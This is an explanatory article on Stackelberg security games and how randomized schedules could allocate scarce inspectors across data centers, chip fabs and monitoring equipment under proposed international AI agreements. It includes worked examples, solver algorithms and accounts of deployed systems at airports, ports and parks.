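# Stackelberg security games and the allocation of scarce inspectors across AI verification sites

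## The problem of too few inspectors and too many sites

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of protecting several places with too few guards. The defender decides how often to protect each place, then chooses the place at random according to those odds. The attacker knows the odds but not the choice, and attacks where it expects to do best. The model is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves first and its rival reacts. Police at Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the US Coast Guard have all used such models to draw up schedules. The same reasoning applies to checking whether a country is keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), where the defender is the inspector, the attacker is the state under inspection, and the places are sites.

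### One visit a month, five data centers

Suppose a state has promised not to train AI models above an agreed size, and an inspectorate can make one visit a month to check. The state has five data centers, A to E, of very different sizes. In arbitrary units, a month of undiscovered forbidden training is worth 12 to the state at site A, 6 at B, 4 at C, 2 at D and 1 at E. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a visit always reveals a violation under way in that month, and that a discovered violation is worth nothing to the state.

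The simplest plan is a fixed rotation that visits A in January, B in February and so on, returning to A in June. The state can predict this schedule. After the January visit, A won't be inspected again until June, so the state violates there from February to May and collects 12 each month. In the month when A is inspected, it violates at B instead and collects 6. It averages 10.8 a month, out of a possible 12. The gap between visits also leaves time for longer violations, which matters because the most capable AI systems take months to train, as Belfield noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). A four-month training run that starts at A the day after the inspectors leave ends before they return, so they have no chance of discovering it.

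Sending every visit to A, the largest site, closes that gap. The state then violates at B every month and collects 6. This is better for the inspector than the rota, but every visit now goes to a site where the state won't violate.

An equal lottery gives each site a 20% chance of inspection every month. Site A receives as many visits as under the rota, one month in five on average, but the state no longer knows which month. A violation at A succeeds with probability 80% and so yields 9.6 on average. The drop from 10.8 to 9.6 comes from unpredictability alone. The effect is much larger for the four-month run. The chance that at least one of four independent draws lands on A is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, compared with zero under the rota.

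Yet 9.6 is still worse for the inspector than the 6 it could secure by visiting A every month. The equal lottery sends 40% of the visits to D and E, where a violation would be worth only 2 or 1 even if the sites were never inspected.

A better lottery sends the inspector to A with probability two thirds and to B with probability one third.

| Site | Value of an undiscovered violation | State's average gain, equal lottery | State's average gain, weighted lottery |
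|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9.6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 4.8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The most the state can now gain on average is 4, and no other schedule with one visit a month can lower that figure. Holding the gain at A to 4 takes two thirds of the visits and holding it to 4 at B takes the remaining third, so any other split raises the gain at one of them. For example, if the inspector shifts five percentage points of the visits from A to D so that the small sites are covered too, the state's average gain at A rises from 4 to 4.6.

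This schedule looks odd because the inspector never visits three of the data centers. The state can also still gain by not complying, because the example attaches no penalty to discovery. The penalty and amount of inspection needed to make the state prefer compliance are a separate question from how best to spread the visits.

### The vocabulary of the game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are the parties who choose, here the inspector and the state. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, such as the 12 for an undiscovered violation at A. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so an 80% chance of 12 and a 20% chance of 0 give 9.6. A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does. The state's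 best response is to violate at A if the inspector uses the equal lottery, and at B if the inspector always visits A.

A mixed strategy is a choice made by lottery with fixed probabilities. The inspector's mixed strategy sets the probability of visiting each site in a given period. The state's best payoff is the highest expected gain it can get from any violation, given those visit probabilities. In the example, the inspector wants to minimize this payoff.

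Commitment means fixing a strategy in advance so that the other side can rely on it when choosing its own. The player who commits is the leader, and the one who observes the commitment and responds is the follower. An inspector who leads commits to the odds of visiting each site but keeps the destination secret until the team arrives. The inspector can let the state know the odds, because the calculation above already assumes that the state knows them and it still cannot expect more than 4 at any site. A state that had to guess the odds could not expect more than that either.

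The inspector also has to keep to the commitment. In any three months, the weighted lottery has about a 30% chance of sending the team to A all three times. If the inspector then goes to B because it feels due, the schedule starts to turn back into a predictable rota.

### Who the players are, and what counts as a site

Several kinds of body could carry out inspections under an AI agreement. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. An agreement between only the United States and China might therefore have each country inspect the other's sites.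 This would create two games, with each government leading in one and following in the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the two roles Verifier and Prover, and note that some agreements require a state to fill both at once.

The state is seldom a single decision-maker. Companies own many of the buildings and chips, and Belfield expected governance of the most advanced AI to concern only five to ten of the largest firms. The simple model treats a government and its companies as one player, which is reasonable if the government directs or shields the violation, but less so if a firm is also cheating its own government.

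A site is any place or piece of equipment that the inspector can examine and where a violation can occur. Data centers are the obvious example, but how many matter depends on the rules and the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would allow no concentration of chips above the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an AI processor made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to single rooms as well as warehouses. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to spread the training of one large model over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. If they can, an inspector cannot dismiss small sites such as D and E as minor.

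The second kind of site includes fabs, which are the factories that make chips, and the packaging plants that assemble processors and memory into finished units. The violation there would be shipping a batch of chips without counting it. There are fewer of these sites, and Belfield observed that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But an uncounted batch could equip a data center that the inspector doesn't know about.

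Monitoring equipment is also a site that needs inspection. A chip that logs its own activity, or a sensor on a power line, saves visits only as long as nobody has tampered with it, and checking for tampering requires the same scarce staff as looking for a forbidden training run. Belfield proposed that inspectors check chips, including any built-in location tracking, for tampering and compare what they find with the data center's usage reports.

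Existing inspectorates show how scarce inspectors can be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That is a little over two per facility. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has roughly 100 inspectors. Permanent presence takes far more people. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. AI inspectors would also be harder to hire. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

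### Proposed agreements and present rights

Researchers have proposed inspection for AI in some detail. Belfield's plan included an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would eventually try out audits and inspections of data centers. A companion treaty on chips would set up a registry, track each advanced chip from owner to owner, and audit holdings at random.

Scher and colleagues go further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips, much as at Votkinsk. Random visits are unnecessary where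 inspectors live on site, so the allocation problem arises at sites without resident inspectors. It would grow if the coalition could later use tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to cut back inspections, as Scher and colleagues hope it can.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly in the data or at a member state's request, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities. Limiting routine visits to those facilities would repeat the mistake of always going to site A, so the plan depends heavily on how well remote monitoring covers the other sites.

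Inspectors with a right of entry would still need the means to learn something from a visit. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computation in data centers are not verifiable today, but could become so with about five years of serious effort. The game's detection probability per visit, which the example set at 100%, might therefore be low at present.

As of late November 2026, no international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter data centers to check on AI. The closest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced after a summit in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The summit produced no formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra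 and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The next round was scheduled for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News.

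Unlike an inspection, an incident channel lets each government decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing them on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

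The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which drew on Reuters. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

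The White House and six American companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters. An auditor hired by the company is not an inspector in the sense of the game, and the accord gives foreign governments no access. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported.

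Anyone who drafts a future right of entry will have to decide how to use it, which raises three questions. How does an inspector compute the odds of visiting each site when there are hundreds of sites and a visit can miss what is there? How should those odds divide visits among data centers, fabs and monitoring equipment? Which of the model's assumptions fail when the follower is a state, which can hide sites, refuse inspectors entry and study their habits for years?

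## The basic game and how its schedule is computed

### Sites, visits and payoffs

The usual form of the model comes from *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). An inspector can make m visits per period to a list of n sites, where m is smaller than n. The state chooses one site and violates there. The outcome depends only on whether the inspector visits that site in that period, so visits to other sites and repeat visits to the same one make no difference.

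Each site therefore has four payoffs, two for each player. Kiekintveld and colleagues illustrate them with these numbers for a single site:

| | Inspector visits the site | Inspector does not visit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's payoff from a violation there | 5 | −20 |
| State's payoff from a violation there | −10 | 30 |

Suppose the inspector visits this site with probability 0.4. A violation there gives the state 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−10) = 14 on average, and gives the inspector 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 5 = −10. In general, write c(i) for the visit probability at site i, S₀(i) for the state's payoff from a violation at i if no visit takes place, and S₁(i) for its payoff if one does. Then:

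State's expected payoff at i = (1 − c(i)) × S₀(i) + c(i) × S₁(i)

The inspector's expected payoff has the same form, with its own values I₀(i) and I₁(i). Each c(i) lies between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most m, the number of visits available.

In a security game, by definition, a visit to any site helps the inspector and hurts the state, so I₁(i) is larger than I₀(i) and S₁(i) is smaller than S₀(i). This excludes, for example, a government that wants inspectors to find a violation so that it can provoke a crisis.

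The players' payoffs do not have to be exact opposites. In the table, the inspector loses 20 and the state gains 30 when a violation goes undiscovered. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that an attacker may care about the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Fare evasion on a metro is an exception, according to Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, because the ticket price a passenger saves is exactly what the operator loses. Games in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss are called zero-sum.

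The model also covers visits that can miss a violation. If a visit reveals a violation with probability d, then S₁(i) is d times the state's payoff when inspectors discover the violation, plus 1 − d times its payoff when they don't. If d is 0, S₁(i) equals S₀(i), and the inspector gains nothing from the visit.

The model also needs only one probability per site. With 100 sites and 10 visits per period, the inspector could visit about 1.7 × 10¹³ different sets of sites. A mixed strategy is a lottery over all of those sets, so writing one out in full could take trillions of probabilities. But only the visit to the violated site matters, so two lotteries with the same visit probability at each site give both players the same expected payoffs. The inspector can therefore work with the 100 visit probabilities and choose the actual sets of sites later.

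### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The inspector can foresee the state's best response to any commitment, so it picks the commitment whose response suits it best. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment by the inspector together with a rule for how the state responds, and it meets these conditions:

1. The state's response to every possible commitment, including those the inspector does not make, gives the state its highest expected payoff.
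2. If several sites tie for the highest payoff, the state chooses the one that is best for the inspector.
3. Given these responses, no other commitment would give the inspector a higher expected payoff.

The second condition seems odd, since a state that is breaking an agreement has no reason to favour the inspectorate. A small game from An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* helps explain it. The leader chooses top or bottom, and the follower chooses left or right. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

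| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If neither player sees the other's choice, the leader plays top, which gives it more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays left, so the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the follower expects 0.5 from left and 1 from right. The commitment therefore makes the follower switch to right, which raises the leader's average payoff to 4.5.

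The leader can do slightly better than a coin toss. Its payoff is higher from top than from bottom, so it should play top as often as it can while the follower still prefers right. The limit is a probability of two thirds, where the follower expects the same payoff from left and right. The leader then averages 4.67 if the follower breaks the tie by playing right, but only 2.67 if the follower plays left.

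A pessimistic leader, who assumed the worse outcome of a tie, would have no best commitment. Playing top 66% of the time is better than 65%, and 66.6% is better than 66%, but at exactly two thirds the payoff drops sharply. The weak Stackelberg equilibrium, which uses this pessimistic assumption, therefore does not always exist, whereas a strong one exists in every Stackelberg game, as Kiekintveld and colleagues note. In practice the leader can stop just short of the tie. At 66% the follower strictly prefers right and the leader still averages 4.66, so the tie-breaking rule makes this example only slightly less realistic.

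### What the inspector and the state must know

The basic game allows one violation. An and Tambe describe games about airports and other infrastructure as single-shot, meaning that the defender may run the same lottery for months but one attack ends the game. They contrast this with poaching, where offenders strike repeatedly and rangers use records of earlier incidents to revise their patrols. A secret training run that would wreck an agreement if discovered resembles the airport case, but diverting a few chips every month or violating at several data centers at once does not.

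The inspector must also know the state's payoffs, meaning what the state would gain from an undiscovered violation at each site and what it would lose if discovered. The state needs to know much less because, as Korzhyk and colleagues point out, a follower who sees the odds can work out its best response without knowing the leader's payoffs. If the two sides moved without seeing each other's choices, each would have to know the other's payoffs, an assumption Korzhyk and colleagues consider harder to justify in practice.

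The state knows the odds but must not know the result of the draw. In Xu's account, the attacker has to plan before the defender draws that day's deployment. For inspections, this means the state must commit to a violation before it learns where the team is going, and it cannot stop and hide the evidence once it finds out.

Finally, the list of sites must be complete. A listed site can go without visits because the calculation has compared it with the others, whereas a hidden site gets none because the inspector doesn't know it exists.

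The state may also prefer to comply. Xu treats the choice not to attack as a dummy target, here an extra "site" with a fixed payoff that no visit can change. The amount of inspection needed to make compliance the state's best option depends on the deterrence threshold, which is separate from the computation below.

### One linear program per site

In one example, a state has five sites, numbered 1 to 5, where an undiscovered violation is worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to the state. A discovered violation is worth −10 at any site. The inspector can make one visit per period, and a visit always detects a violation. If the inspector visits site 1 with probability c, the state's expected payoff from a violation there is 10 × (1 − c) − 10 × c = 10 − 20c. Each percentage point added to c lowers that payoff by 0.2.

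Suppose also that the inspector loses 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 from an undiscovered violation at the same five sites, and nothing from one it discovers.

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for computing the best commitment in any two-player game of this type. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The difficulty is that the inspector's payoff depends on where the state violates, which depends on the visit probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore assume a particular choice by the state, solve the problem under that assumption, and repeat this for every choice the state could make.

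For the guess that the state violates at site 4, the linear program is:

- Choose c(1) to c(5) to make the inspector's expected payoff from a violation at site 4 as high as possible.
- The state's expected payoff at site 4 must be at least as high as at each other site.
- Each visit probability must lie between 0 and 1, and together they must not exceed 1.

The second line ensures that the guess is correct by allowing only visit probabilities at which site 4 is at least as good for the state as any other site. The inspector solves five such programs, one for each site, and keeps the solution with the highest payoff.

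| Site | Value of an undiscovered violation | Visit probability | State's expected payoff | Inspector's expected loss if the violation is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.374 | 2.53 | 6.26 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.304 | 2.53 | 5.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.217 | 2.53 | 4.70 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.105 | 2.53 | 3.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | no solution |

The programs for sites 1 to 4 all return the same visit probabilities. The program for site 5 has no solution, because the state would choose site 5 only if the inspector held the state's payoff at the other four sites to 2 or less, which takes 1.126 visits per period. The expected loss is smallest at site 4, at 3.58, so the state violates there in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

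That prediction depends on the tie-breaking rule, since the state expects 2.53 at each of the first four sites. But the inspector can make the state strictly prefer site 4 by cutting visits there from 10.5% to 10% and spreading the difference over the first three sites. The state then expects 2.60 at site 4 and 2.50 at the others, and the inspector's expected loss rises only from 3.58 to 3.60.

With one visit per period, each program has one unknown per site. With several visits, Conitzer and Sandholm's general method needs an unknown for every set of sites the inspector could visit, which brings back the trillions of possibilities. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided this by writing the problem in terms of visit probabilities. Their first algorithm, ERASER, also combined the separate programs into one, with an on-off variable for each site that indicates whether the state violates there.

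### Raising visit probabilities until the best sites tie

The four solutions in the table are identical, which suggests a shortcut that Kiekintveld and colleagues turned into an algorithm called ORIGAMI ("Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference"). It lowers the state's payoff at the most attractive sites together, so that the state stays indifferent among them, instead of guessing the state's choice. Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, call this kind of method water-filling, by analogy with water that settles at one level across a basin.

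The steps are:

1. Sort the sites by the state's payoff from a violation without a visit, highest first. Set every visit probability to zero.
2. Work out the visits needed to lower the state's payoff at the top site to the level of the next site.
3. If enough visits are available, assign them, and add the next site to the group of tied sites.
4. Repeat, each time lowering the whole group to the level of the next site on the list.
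5. When the remaining visits are too few to reach the next level, divide them so that the group falls together as far as it can.

To bring the state's payoff at a site down to k, the inspector must visit that site with probability (S₀ − k) / (S₀ − S₁). In the example, this probability is (10 − k)/20 at site 1, (8 − k)/18 at site 2, (6 − k)/16 at site 3 and (4 − k)/14 at site 4.

| State's best payoff | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Visits needed |
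|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.222 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.647 |
| 2.53 | 0.374 | 0.304 | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.143 | 0 | 1.126 |

The inspector can lower the state's best payoff to 4 with 0.647 of its one visit, but the remaining 0.353 is not enough to reach the last row. It therefore divides the remainder among sites 1 to 4. Lowering the payoff by one unit takes 1/20 of a visit at site 1, 1/18 at site 2, 1/16 at site 3 and 1/14 at site 4, or 0.239 in total, so the remainder lowers the payoff by 0.353/0.239, or about 1.47, to 2.53.

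Site 5 gets no visits because the state can gain only 2 there even if no inspector comes, and it expects 2.53 elsewhere. As with the smallest data centers in the earlier example, covering it would take visits away from sites where they reduce the state's expected gain. Site 5 would receive visits only if the inspector could make more than 1.126 visits per period.

No other commitment gives the inspector a better result. Holding the state's payoff below 2.53 at every site would take more than one visit per period. Visiting site 4 more often wouldn't help the inspector either, because it would mean fewer visits to site 1, 2 or 3. The state would then prefer the site that lost visits, where the inspector loses more.

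As long as a visit helps the inspector and hurts the state at every site, the visit probabilities depend only on the state's payoffs, not on the inspector's losses. An inspectorate's member governments might disagree about how dangerous a violation at each site would be, but they need to agree only on what the state stands to gain and lose. The schedule then depends entirely on that judgement.

If a visit in the example detects a violation only half the time, the same method assigns about 51% of visits to site 1, 35% to site 2 and 14% to site 3. Site 4 no longer gets any, and the state's best payoff rises from 2.53 to 4.88. The inspector has to concentrate on fewer sites because each site needs twice as many visits for the same effect.

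ORIGAMI also stops if the visit probability at some site reaches 1. Suppose that there are two visits per period and that visits to site 1 detect a violation only 20% of the time, while visits elsewhere always do. Even if an inspector visits site 1 in every period, the state's expected payoff from a violation there is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Reducing the payoff at site 2 to 6 takes another 0.11 of a visit. The remaining 0.89 of a visit cannot lower the state's best payoff, because the state can still expect 6 at site 1. Adding inspectors would not change this, though improving detection at site 1 would.

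The shortcut makes very large games manageable. In tests by Kiekintveld and colleagues, an earlier general-purpose solver took 4.68 minutes on games with 20 sites and 5 visits, while ERASER took 0.002 seconds. With 3,000 sites and 25 visits, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial, ORIGAMI solved a game with a million sites and 10,000 visits in about an hour and a half, on a computer from the 2000s with 2 gigabytes of memory. An inspectorate with 1,300 facilities, as many as the IAEA has, could therefore easily compute its visit probabilities, provided that its teams could go to any combination of sites.

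### Turning probabilities into a schedule

The inspector chooses which site to visit by a random draw. With one visit per period, the inspector can lay the sites end to end on a line of length 1, giving each a segment as long as its visit probability. In the five-site example, site 1's segment runs from 0 to 0.374, and the segments for sites 2, 3 and 4 end at 0.678, 0.895 and 1. The inspector draws a random number between 0 and 1 and visits the site whose segment contains it. If the number is 0.70, the team visits site 3.

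Over twelve monthly draws, site 1 would receive about 4.5 visits on average and site 4 about 1.3. Site 4 has a 26% chance of receiving no visits all year, and the inspector should keep to the draw even if that happens.

Choosing sites at random takes more care when there are two visits per period. Suppose the visit probabilities at five sites are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2. Tossing a separate weighted coin for each site would match these probabilities, but it would call for three or more visits in about 31% of periods and none in about 7%. Drawing two sites one after the other, with odds in proportion to their probabilities, can pick the same site twice, so it sends a team to the first site on the list in only 51% of periods instead of 60%.

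A longer line avoids both problems. The inspector lays the sites end to end on a line of length 2:

| Site | Visit probability | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.0 |

It then draws one random number r between 0 and 1 and visits the sites at r and r + 1. If r is 0.35, the two points are 0.35 and 1.35, so the teams go to sites 1 and 3. No stretch is longer than 1, so two points exactly 1 apart cannot land on the same site. The possible outcomes are:

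| Value of r | Sites visited | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 and 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2 and 5 | 0.2 |

The probabilities of the rows that contain a site add up to its visit probability. Site 2, for example, appears with probability 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5. For m visits, the line has length m and the inspector visits the sites at r, r + 1, r + 2 and so on.

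This works for any visit probabilities that add up to m. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved more generally that if teams can go anywhere, some lottery over sets of sites always matches the computed probabilities, and they used a linear program to find it. Xu shows that some best schedule for n sites mixes at most n + 1 different sets, so five sites require at most six.

When a lottery has few outcomes, the state can learn about one team's destination by seeing where the other team arrives. In the table, site 3 appears only with site 1, so if the state sees a team arrive at site 2, it knows that the other team isn't going to site 3 in that period. The inspector can prevent this inference by shuffling the order of the sites on the line before each draw. Shuffling leaves every visit probability unchanged and makes all ten pairs possible.

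### Where the computation becomes hard

The shortcut depends on the inspector facing one state with known payoffs, but an inspector may not know which of several kinds of state it faces. One government might want a large training run for its armed forces, while another might want uncounted chips for its companies, and they would rank data centers and fabs differently. Game theorists call each kind a type, and a game in which the leader knows only the probability of each type is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) presents DOBSS, a solver for these games.

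Having several types makes the schedule harder to compute because each type has its own best response to the same visit probabilities. With five sites and two types, there are 25 combinations of responses, and the guess-and-check method requires solving a linear program for each. With 50 sites and five types, there are more than 300 million combinations. DOBSS avoids listing them by giving each type its own on-off variables within a single program. An and Tambe report that ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, uses DOBSS to model attackers with different capabilities and preferences.

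DOBSS speeds up the search, but the problem is still NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing explosively as cases get larger. Korzhyk and colleagues add that even a good approximation cannot be guaranteed unless P = NP, which would overturn a central conjecture of computer science. They also note that such solvers list every possible allocation of the defender's resources, so they are practical only for small games. The airport game was small enough, with 784 possible actions for six dog teams and eight terminals in the data that Kiekintveld and colleagues used.

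A different problem arises when one trip covers several sites, because the inspector then has to choose trips rather than individual sites. For example, a team that flies to a distant province might inspect two data centers there before it returns. Suppose that one team covers three sites and that the only practical trips are to sites 1 and 2 or to sites 2 and 3. Choosing between the trips with a fair coin toss gives visit probabilities of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Unless the team can skip site 2, the inspector cannot visit sites 1 and 3 with probability 0.5 each without always visiting site 2 as well, however unimportant it is.

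Air marshals face this constraint because they have to fly home. Kiekintveld and colleagues extended ERASER to round trips of two flights and tested it on a week of real flight data with hypothetical payoffs. The extended version solved the larger test in 1.57 seconds, whereas DOBSS ran out of memory after more than seven minutes. For some other trip patterns, though, the computed visit probabilities may be impossible to produce with any lottery over real trips. Simple approximations came close to those probabilities on realistic data.

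Whether trips make a problem intractable depends on which trips are possible. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, found that some cases are NP-hard. Xu later traced the difficulty to a simpler problem, in which each site has a weight and the goal is to find the feasible plan of visits with the largest total weight. Xu proved that a fast method exists for the security game, whatever the payoffs, if and only if one exists for this simpler problem.

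Xu's result lets an inspectorate judge in advance how hard its scheduling will be. If any team can visit any one site, the best plan is to visit the sites with the largest weights. If chip specialists can inspect only fabs and other teams only data centers, the inspectorate has to match teams to sites, which can also be computed quickly. But if each trip covers a group of sites and the groups overlap, choosing the best set of trips is NP-hard in general.

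Large problems of this kind can still be solved in practice. One technique that Xu mentions, column generation, starts with a few trips and finds the best lottery over them. It then searches for another trip that would improve the result, adds it and solves again, stopping when no such trip exists. This avoids having to list every trip. IRIS, the program that schedules US air marshals, uses a faster algorithm called ASPEN instead of DOBSS, and An and Tambe report that it handles thousands of flights a day.

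More than one inspectorate may also operate in the same country, such as an international agency and a rival government's inspectors. Song and colleagues studied games with several defenders who choose their schedules separately and care about different targets. Extra visits by one inspectorate can push the violation toward a site that matters more to another. If their trips cover fixed groups of sites, there may be no stable outcome, meaning that wherever the state would violate, one of the inspectorates could do better by changing its schedule. Song and colleagues proved that, with two defenders, a stable outcome exists and is quick to compute if teams may skip some of the sites on a trip.

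## Randomized schedules in use at airports, at ports and under treaties

Security games went into daily use in August 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a computer to randomize where they placed checkpoints and dog patrols. Five more systems followed, for air marshals, the Coast Guard, airport security staff, transit police and wildlife rangers. The computer scientist Milind Tambe led the research behind all six. He and his collaborators wrote many of the evaluations, so much of the evidence on whether the systems work comes from their designers.

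| System | User | Sites | What it schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Roads into the airport and eight terminals | Checkpoints and dog teams |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshal Service | International flights | Marshals on round trips |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Infrastructure in ports, and ferries | Patrol boats |
| GUARDS | Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Airports | Officers across hundreds of security activities |
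| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Metro trains and stations | Ticket inspections |
| PAWS | Park rangers | Squares of land, 1 km by 1 km | Ranger patrols |

### Where the payoffs come from

The researchers set ARMOR's payoffs by consulting airport safety experts at length about what an attack on each terminal would mean for the attacker and the defender. The values ultimately reflected the number of lives at risk, according to Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) in *AI for Social Impact*. The airport supplied passenger data by time of day and area of the site.

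ARMOR uses these values to compute probabilities for whole deployments. In an example from *Game Theory and Security* (Tambe, 2022), dog teams cover terminals 2, 5 and 6 at 8 a.m. with probability 0.17, and terminals 3, 5 and 7 with probability 0.33.

Experts could hardly value thousands of flights a day one by one, so they judge the attributes of flights, including the number of passengers, the populations of the cities at either end and any special events that raise the risk. IRIS uses these judgements to calculate the value of every flight.

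TRUSTS has the easiest task, because its payoffs are sums of money. Los Angeles Metro has no barriers that force passengers to buy a ticket, so it relies on inspections and fines. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, reports that the system had about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year to fare evasion. TRUSTS is designed to find the patrols that maximize total revenue from tickets and fines.

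PAWS uses a machine-learning model to predict where poachers will set wire snares next, based on rangers' logs of their routes and the snares they find. The model takes account of animal density, slope, land cover and how often rangers have patrolled each square. Rangers can walk past a snare without seeing it, so the model also has to allow for snares in squares where none were recorded. Good predictions are badly needed because there are so few rangers. At one point, 60 of them patrolled Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which covers almost 4,000 square kilometers.

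An AI inspectorate would have no record of past violations, so it would have to start from expert judgement, as ARMOR did. It could borrow the attribute method from IRIS and score data centers by chip count or power supply. Experts would still have to decide what each attribute is worth to the state.

### Schedules that staff can follow

A schedule that looks optimal on paper may be impossible to carry out, and the first TRUSTS schedules failed for this reason. Trains ran late, travelers stopped officers to ask for directions, and arrests took officers off their route. A patrol that missed one train could not follow the rest of its schedule.

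The researchers replaced the fixed timetable with a plan based on a Markov decision process, which accounts for the probability of a delay at each step. The plan specifies what a patrol should do next from any place and time it might be in. An and Tambe describe how officers carried these plans on smartphones, which updated the schedule after an interruption. The same technique would suit an inspectorate whose teams visit several sites on a trip, because a team can lose a day to a cancelled flight or an argument at a gate.

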